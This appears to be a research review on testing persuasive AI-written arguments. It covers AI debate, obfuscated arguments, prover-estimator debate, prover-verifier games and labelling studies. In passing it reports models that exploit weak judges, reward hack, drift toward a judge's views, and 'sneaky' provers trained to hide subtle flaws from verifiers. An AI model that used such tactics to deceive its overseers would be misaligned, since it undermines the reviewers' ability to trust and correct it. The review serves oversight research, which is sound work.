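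All these experiments used models that had already been trained, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) summarise three results from the newer research on such training. In 2024, training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained models by debate with a weaker model as judge. The models improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2026, found that debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) compared with ordinary training on a model's ratings.

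### Debates about subjective questions

The original proposal for debate doesn't restrict it to questions of fact. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists the choice between two immigration policies as a possible subject, alongside a system of equations. The main experiment on such policy and value questions is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). It began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, along with disputed matters such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

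The researchers first asked the four debaters (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

Next, each model was told that it would have to persuade a judge, and was given a description of a judge likely to disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty above revenge was given a description of a vindictive judge. When asked to choose a side to defend, the models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without such a description. This is a problem for the original version of debate, in which the models choose their own answers. If both choose the answer the judge already favors, neither argues for the other side.

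In the debates, the models argued for both sides, in three turns of about 200 words. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not assigned a persona. Carro and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All four debaters had a higher rating when they defended what they believed, and they were also more persuasive on that side when they argued alone. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker usually won in five of the six pairings.

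Carro and colleagues (2025) take this result as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Because their questions have no answer key, they define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A debater who sincerely holds a mistaken view isn't lying in this sense, and the result suggests that sincerity would make it more persuasive. Suppose that a model's prior beliefs on some set of philosophical questions are right 60% of the time, and that debate always favours the side the model believes. The judge's verdicts will then be right 60% of the time, no better than if she had asked the model for its opinion. But after reading three rounds of argument for that opinion, she might feel much surer of it.

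It also isn't clear that the models argued better for positions they believed. The judge chose the same side in 84.5% of the debates about a given question, whichever models were arguing. It apparently had its own opinions, and a debater that shared them would win more often when defending them, without arguing any better. The models probably shared many of the judge's opinions, since they agreed with each other on whole groups of dilemmas. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. Some positions may also be easier to defend, and models may tend to believe those.

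A further test fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If models argued better for what they believe, the ratings should have gone the other way. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they doubt whether this applies to AI. A simpler reading is that GPT-5 often preferred the worse argument because GPT-5 agreed with its conclusion. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no human judges and nobody knew the right answers.

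### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime number example, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the other debater to locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

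Suppose Alice says a company's 1,000 invoices are all correct, but exactly one is wrong. Bob, an experienced auditor, can tell from the overall pattern that there must be a mistake, but neither he nor Alice knows where it is. The judge has time to check ten invoices, so she has a 1% chance of finding the error. Now suppose a second company's invoices are all correct, and a dishonest Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge checks ten and finds no errors, but 99% of the time she would also find none at the first company. A clean check is therefore almost no evidence that the accounts are right (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or 1.01).

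In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime. Computers can quickly show that it isn't, but nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these premises must be false but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because she could learn that factors are hard to find. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

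A debater can argue for a wrong answer without knowing which of the supporting claims are false. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest person would say and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false premises from which the answer can be derived.

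Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can verify only two kinds of argument: those short enough for someone to check nearly every step, and those robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. The experts' confidence may rest on experience, and the argument they write may be structured quite differently from their reasons.

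### Later protocols and what they assume

Barnes and Christiano had already found remedies for other tricks, such as using a vague word and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient. In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which hasn't seen what followed, and show the judge any contradiction between the copy's answers and the debater's. This remedy assumes that the copy can't guess what the debater will need later. It doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because if the debater doesn't know where its own error is, its copy can't reveal the error either.

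In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which in theory lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing instead of requiring perfect players. It assumes that the debater could write out the whole argument in steps that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this assumption can fail because an AI may reach an answer by a short route when the version in human steps is far too long for it to produce. Breaking the problem into parts and following only one of them avoids writing everything out, but makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

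Prover-estimator debate (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is the most direct reply. As UK AISI describes the problem, the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computing, but the honest debater would have to solve a far harder problem to answer it. In the new protocol, Alice breaks her claim into parts, Bob gives each part a probability, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, so Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. For the first company, Bob can say that each invoice is 99.9% likely to be correct. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and Alice can't name an invoice for which his estimate is clearly off.

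A dishonest Bob can use the same move against the second company. The true figure there is 100% for every invoice, but no judge can tell 99.9% from 100%, so the honest Alice can't prove her case. The protocol's guarantees therefore assume stability, which means roughly that the true answer has some argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A chain of a thousand steps that must all hold is not stable, so Bob can block it whether the argument is good or bad.

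### What carries over to conceptual questions

A reviewer reading a philosophical argument is more like Kenton's judges than Khan's, because she has the whole argument in front of her and the debaters have no hidden story to quote. Debate gave judges in that position little or no advantage over answering alone. It may help more if the reviewer is new to the subject, because a debater can tell her about an objection she has never heard of, and she can judge for herself whether it works.

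Debate probably keeps its advantage over a single advocate on conceptual questions, because that advantage comes from having someone present the other side, which doesn't require an answer key. The finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate is much less likely to hold there. It was clear only where the judge could rely on verified quotations, and on conceptual questions nobody could tell if it failed.

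The original proposal also needs a debate to end in a statement that the judge can assess correctly. Some conceptual disputes can end this way. For example, a debate about Aunt Dahlia's argument could end with the reply that defeats the weak critique, which the judge can check by thinking about it. But the dispute about poverty and freedom would end in an intuition on which the experts still disagreed after all their discussion, and two models could hardly take it further. Irving and colleagues themselves wondered whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

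Their rule that one exposed flaw is enough to lose suits deductive arguments, but a cogent argument may rest on several weak reasons and survive the loss of one. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. But small differences in confidence add up. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 97% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 74%. At 90% each, it is 35%. Few readers can tell a philosophical premise that deserves 97% from one that deserves 90%, so long conceptual arguments are often unstable in the way that prover-estimator debate rules out.

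Both debaters may also make the same mistake. Two copies of one model will tend to miss the same objection, and a judge with the same training will not notice that it is missing. Using different models or a human opponent would reduce this risk.

On many conceptual questions, the honest answer may be that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance if it can defend the admission against an opponent who claims to know more. But they warn that debate is useless if a debater can always win by saying that nothing is certain. Someone could later work out the answer to a question about prime numbers and see whether the debater gave up too early, but nobody could check a debate about free will this way.

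## What can a reviewer do to test a compelling argument?

A reviewer who works alone can't train two models to debate each other, but she can run simpler tests on an argument or on her own judgement. A test is only useful if wrong arguments fail it more often than right ones. Becoming more sceptical of everything doesn't achieve this. Suppose Felix's arguments convinced her half as often as before, 45% of the time when he is right and 37.5% when he is wrong. She would accept fewer arguments, but the likelihood ratio would still be 1.2, so she would learn no more from being convinced.

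### Ask for the opposite conclusion

The quickest test is to ask the same model, in a new conversation, for the best case against the conclusion, and compare the two. If both convince the reviewer, she knows the model can convince her of something false, because the two conclusions can't both be right. If the second case is clearly weaker, there are probably better reasons for the original conclusion than against it.

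Repeating the test over several questions also puts an upper limit on the likelihood ratio, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose the reviewer reads opposing cases on 20 questions. Both cases convince her on 12 questions, only one does on 6, and neither does on 2. One conclusion in each pair is wrong, so she was convinced of a wrong conclusion at least 12 times, and of a right one at most 18 times, if the right side won all six split pairs. Ignoring chance variation, her likelihood ratio for this model is at most 18/12, or 1.5, so one convincing case can raise a prior of 0.3 to at most 0.39.

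The evidence for the test is indirect. In studies by Liu and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, models argued for both right and wrong answers, but no participant read both cases on the same question. Participants who were unsure found the two kinds of case about equally convincing, so an unsure reviewer will often find both cases convincing. She then knows that she should ignore her sense of being convinced, but still doesn't know which side is right.

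*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of correct and flawed answers in which experts marked the errors. For 113 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued for both possible answers. Experts checked these arguments sentence by sentence, without comparing the two sides as wholes. In surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 of the 2,383 sentences. Half of the arguments defended a wrong answer, so even if all 598 sentences came from those arguments, about half of the sentences defending wrong answers would have passed at least one reviewer (assuming that both sides wrote about the same amount). An argument for a wrong answer can therefore consist largely of acceptable sentences, and the opposing case may show what they leave out.

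It may also leave out the same thing, because models tend to make the same few arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. In a typical debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended sensible hygiene without the anxiety. Of the nine human writers, one discussed religious purification and another said that standards of hygiene differ between cultures. The newspaper invited its writers and presumably wanted them to disagree, so the gap between models and ordinary writers is probably smaller.

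Asking models for varied arguments helps a reviewer find more objections. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model covered about half of the human main arguments. The five models together covered 73.9%, including 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. A reviewer should therefore ask several companies' models for several opposing cases each, and still expect to miss some of the unusual objections.

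The order in which a reviewer reads the two cases may matter too. If the first case convinces her, she will probably read the second more critically, although the second speaker usually won in the debates between models that Carro and colleagues studied in 2025. She can read the opposing case first on half of the questions, or give the two cases to different people. The opposing case must also argue simply that the conclusion is false. If it defends a rival moral theory instead, both conclusions could be wrong.

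### Plant flaws and count how many get through

This test measures the reviewer's judgment, not the argument. Someone mixes, say, 20 sound arguments with 20 similar ones with a planted flaw, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each without knowing which are flawed.

| | Sound arguments | Flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 9 |
| Rejected | 2 | 11 |

A reviewer who accepts 90% of the sound arguments and 45% of the flawed ones has a likelihood ratio of 2 for acceptance. If 30% of the arguments she normally reads are sound, one that she accepts has a 46% chance of being sound. Her rejections are more informative, because their likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.55, or 0.18, which lowers the probability from 30% to 7%.

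Twenty arguments of each kind are too few for a precise answer. The 95% interval for her ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so the probability that an accepted argument is sound could be from 0.34 to 0.59. At the lower end, her acceptance means no more than being convinced by Felix. With 200 of each kind and the same rates, the interval for the ratio would narrow to 1.7 to 2.3, and the probability would be between 0.42 and 0.50. Cooper and colleagues' experts needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At that speed, 40 arguments take three to ten hours, and 400 take 33 to 100 hours.

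Recchia and colleagues measured the same two rates for experts on several kinds of material. The errors in the first row of the table are ones the model made by itself, and those in the second come from arguments that models wrote for both sides of a question. Only the programs contain planted bugs.

| Material | Accepted when correct | Accepted when flawed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers to hard medical questions | 92% | 56% | 1.7 |
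| Single sentences from legal arguments | 96% | 18% | 5.2 |
| Short computer programs | 99% | 2% | 45 |

The clinicians typically spent 29 minutes on a medical question and could search the internet, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The researchers had picked questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to medical advice in general, but it does show that time and expertise don't guarantee a high ratio. Programs are much easier to judge, because a programmer can run a test case. Reviewing philosophy is probably more like the clinicians' task than the programmers'.

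A reviewer can reject a flawed argument without finding its flaw. On the flawed medical answers, a clinician described the same error as the reference expert only 34% of the time. The hardest cases were explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason, where the experts identified the recorded error only 26% of the time. A test should therefore ask the reviewer to name the flaw, or she may get credit for a lucky rejection.

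Planting good flaws takes a lot of work. For a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts rewrote 165 of the 198 drafts to make them more deceptive or otherwise better. Knowing about the flaws can also change how people read. Partway through the medical study, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician then agreed with the model less often (58% instead of 69%) and with the answer key more often, while the others didn't change. A reviewer who knows she is taking a test may therefore read more strictly than she does at work. Mixing flawed arguments into her usual work, with her general consent, would be more realistic.

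In conceptual fields, it is hard to find arguments that are certainly sound, but easier to make ones that are certainly flawed, for instance by reversing a step so that the conclusion no longer follows. A reviewer can learn something by testing herself on the flawed arguments alone. If she accepts 45% of them, her likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1/0.45, or 2.2, even if she accepts every sound argument. Given the same prior, an argument she accepts then has at most a 49% chance of being sound.

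### Rewrite the argument in short, plain form

In the live chats of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the models lost their lead over the best humans when they had to write as briefly and slowly as people do. This suggests that a reviewer could shorten an argument before judging it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied 3,016 pairs of replies on ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Among nine features, length was the best predictor of success, and confident wording helped slightly. Longer replies may also contain better reasons, so this doesn't prove that length alone persuades.

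To run the test, the reviewer writes down the conclusion and every premise it needs, one plain sentence each, without repetition or credentials. For the argument that explains summer by comparing the Sun to a fire, she has to write down the unstated premise that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and she can then check whether it is true. A sound argument should lose little of its strength when rewritten this way, because its strength comes from its premises, which the rewriting keeps.

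She can also rate the original and the plain version separately, ideally some time apart. If her verdict changes a lot, the wording was probably influencing her. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the same idea to check a model trained to predict expert ratings of conceptual arguments. Training improved the model's predictions, and the improvement persisted on rewritten critiques, so the model hadn't only learned to recognise a style. Nobody appears to have tested whether rewriting helps human reviewers tell good arguments from bad ones.

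A model can do the rewriting, but it may repair a gap, which makes a bad argument look good, or drop a qualification, which makes a good one look bad. The reviewer would have to compare the two versions to catch these changes, which takes some of the time she hoped to save. Some philosophical arguments also depend on the details of an example. The objection about the government that removes people's legs would lose most of its force if it were reduced to the claim that natural and imposed limits on freedom are alike. The rewriter should therefore keep any example that serves as a premise.

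### Ask models for criticism

A critic helps a reviewer if confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Recchia and colleagues describe two early experiments with models as critics. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries of texts together with a model's critiques, and people found about 50% more flaws than they did alone. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that a model had written, and used the results to train models as critics. People could check these criticisms against the text or the program, but a conceptual criticism may be as hard to judge as the argument itself.

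A reviewer who uses a model to check an argument will probably find more flaws by asking "Which step doesn't follow?" than by asking "What do you think of this paper?" *FLAWS* (2025) cites 2023 research by Liu and Shah, who found that models were poor at noticing flaws when asked for a general review and did better when told to look for errors.

Models can also raise too many objections. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), human reviewers treat a paper's main text and appendix differently, but recent models treat the whole paper as one unit. The study didn't check whether the models' criticisms were correct. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem when AI reviewers listed fatal objections among minor ones. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) found an older model's critiques consistent but "hardly insightful", and academics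 rated them lower than the abstracts it wrote. A reviewer can ask the model which single objection would defeat the argument if it were correct, but she then relies on the model's judgment of what matters, which seems to be weak.

A model's criticism can also persuade a reviewer. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) reports that feedback from models can change how reviewers revise their own reviews. A reviewer who writes down her verdict before reading the model's can see whether a specific point changed her mind.

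Some reviewers may want a model to judge the argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure how well models do this. They combine a collection of rated arguments, which has grown to 1,461, with tests of consistency and of reasoning about decisions. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100 overall, where 0 is random guessing. The researchers estimate that a perfect model would score about 91, because expert ratings are noisy. On the rated arguments alone, a perfect model would score about 85, and they loosely expect models to start approaching that score within about a year.

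A model that reaches the ceiling will agree with these experts about as well as possible, but the experts may share a mistake. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on the expert ratings improved mostly at telling low-quality critiques apart, many of which were written by models. Such a judge could save a reviewer time by filtering out weak arguments, but may help less with an argument that is compelling and subtly wrong.

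Models also react to the form of an argument. Chen and colleagues showed eight models the ChangeMyView replies and asked whether each reply would change the poster's mind. Bullet points and other formatting raised the odds that a model said yes by about 5%. They raised the odds that the human poster changed their mind by about 6%, though this result just missed the threshold for significance. The study's abstract presents the effect on models as a difference from people, but the effect looks small and no greater than it is in people.

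More worryingly, the same study found that people were more often persuaded by replies that used different words from the original post, a rough sign of new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. Together with the narrow range of arguments that models produce, this suggests that a model critic may fail to think of an unusual objection and underrate it when a person raises it. Kim and colleagues likewise found that automatic evaluators built to predict human preferences favoured common arguments and essays written by models.

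In Chen and colleagues' study, the models' predictions of whether a reply had changed somebody's mind agreed only slightly with what had happened, scoring 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't necessarily make the models bad judges of soundness, because people often change their minds for bad reasons. Confident wording, for example, helped persuade people but had no clear effect on the models.

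### Use models trained to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that exposes its mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

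The researchers then made the training a game with three roles.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model in a "helpful" role earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The same larger model, in a "sneaky" role, earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the game repeats.

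The aim is a verifier that accepts every right solution and no wrong one, however hard the author tries to fool it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, P(convinced | right) would be 1 and P(convinced | wrong) would be 0. Real models only approach this. Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and more of the helpful solutions were correct. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. The researchers were surprised that the benefit carried over to people.

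The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge because their flaws became subtler, though that part of the human study had design problems. A sneaky model could therefore supply planted flaws that no human would think of, at least in subjects with known answers. Training for checkability also reduces accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put it at 60% correct answers, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

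Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by separating the two jobs. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy stayed at 57%, whereas a single model trained for both jobs reached only 22% in their small experiment. The translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They also measured only whether the final answer stayed the same, which would be a weak check on a rewritten philosophical argument, because two arguments can reach the same conclusion from entirely different premises.

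All of this needs an answer key, because without one a developer can't reward the helpful role for being right or the sneaky role for being wrong. Expert ratings could replace the key, but the models would then learn to satisfy the raters, even where the raters share a mistake. Kirchner and colleagues also found that the game failed when the verifier was about as large as the author model, possibly because the sneaky model could then predict the verifier's mistakes. They don't test what happens when the author model is far more capable than any human reader.

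### Label the text as AI-written

Labels are easy to add, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. In most experiments, labels have not had the hoped-for effect of making readers look more closely. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans the same policy messages written by GPT-4o. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI, told others that it was a human expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

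The newest experiment also tested a stronger disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat about a policy with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for it.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" | 13.1 points |
| "AI-generated", plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

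Nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI, including 98–99% of the people who saw no label, so the plain label added little information. Participants who read the fuller disclosure learned which side the chatbot would argue for, how it would persuade, and that it had been told to hide its goal. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

Halving the arguments' effect isn't evidence that the disclosure improved readers' judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied policy opinions, so they couldn't compare right conclusions with wrong ones. If the disclosure weakens arguments for both by the same proportion, the likelihood ratio stays the same, and being persuaded is no better a sign that a conclusion is right. A research argument may also have no hidden goal for a reviewer to discover, because the user may have asked the model only for its best answer.

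Strong warnings can also change what people think of a model without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this on 2,610 people who received advice from a flattering model. A plain AI label had no significant effect. Warnings about the flattery made people rate the model as less objective, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. Labels did have an effect in some older studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments significantly less persuasive if they had an AI label. Such ratings can differ from actual changes in belief.

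Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Three models also rated the comments. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The text of each comment was the same whichever label it carried.

| Judge | Fallacious comments | Other comments | Gap |
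|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.4 |
| People, "written by AI" | 2.53 | 3.84 | 1.3 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.7 |

The 3.84 is an average over all the labels. The labels made little difference to the ratings of the other comments. An AI label didn't help people, but the "human" label made them much more lenient towards bad reasoning. "Written by human with AI assistance" had the same effect, with a rating of 3.37 for fallacious comments. People who saw one of these last two labels also finished about three minutes sooner.

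The models' ratings hardly depended on the label, but only Gemini separated good from bad reasoning nearly as well as people who saw no label. Hiding the author's name therefore looks more useful than adding an AI label. This matters for research papers, which usually carry human names even if a model wrote most of the text. Nahar and colleagues tested members of the public on short comments, so the effect on a specialist reading a long paper could be smaller.

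### Judge again after a delay

The last test is to set the argument aside for a week and judge it again. A good impression that came from fluent writing may fade, while the logic stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the models' effect on political views had gone after about ten months. But political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the result doesn't show whether people drop wrong conclusions sooner than right ones. If they drop both at the same rate, waiting doesn't raise the share of their remaining conclusions that are right.

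A reviewer should write down her objections on the first day rather than rely later on how convinced she feels. The sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, suggests that people can forget why they doubted a conclusion but remember the conclusion itself. A week later, before rereading the text, she can try to reconstruct the premises from memory. If she can't reconstruct a step, she may never have understood it.

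A reviewer could test whether waiting helps by judging a set of arguments, some with planted flaws, before and after a delay. Suppose the reviewer with a likelihood ratio of 2 judges the same 40 arguments again after a week and accepts 17 of the sound ones and 5 of the flawed ones. Her ratio rises to 3.4, and the probability that an accepted argument is sound rises from 0.46 to 0.59. Some of the improvement might come from reading the text twice, so a second group of reviewers should reread the arguments on the same day. Cooper's ratings moved closer to the other experts' when she rechecked them, but that tested a second look rather than a delay. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of a delay on arguments of known quality.

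### Which tests work without an answer key?

Conceptual questions have no answer key, and most of the tests have hardly any record on them.

| Test | Without certified answers | Tried on conceptual arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite conclusion | Works, and limits the likelihood ratio | Only with a model as judge |
| Planted flaws | The flawed half still works | Apparently not |
| Plain rewriting | Works if someone checks the rewrite | Only to test a model judge |
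| Criticism by models | Works if the reviewer can judge the criticism | Yes, by comparing models with expert raters |
| Training for checkability | Doesn't work in its present form | Apparently not |
| AI label | Works, but has little effect | Apparently not on philosophy or alignment research |
| Delay | Possible, but of unknown value | Apparently not |

Even the experiments on criticism measure how well models rate arguments, not whether reading a model's critique helps a human reviewer make better decisions. The most useful missing experiment would have philosophers judge arguments with planted flaws, both with and without a model's critique, and compare how many they accept in each case.

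Cooper and colleagues use another check that needs no answer key. They ask a model for related probabilities in separate conversations and test whether the answers are consistent. For example, a claim can't be less probable than the same claim combined with another one. Their test has nearly 14,000 such constraints, 567 of which they checked by hand, and the best models still score well below the maximum.

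A reviewer can test a valid argument by asking the model how likely the premises are to all be true, then asking in a fresh conversation how likely the conclusion is. If the model gives the premises 70%, the conclusion must be at least 70% likely too. If it gives the conclusion only 50%, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The premises may deserve less confidence, so the reviewer should look at them first. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since someone who believed in the aether could have answered consistently about it.
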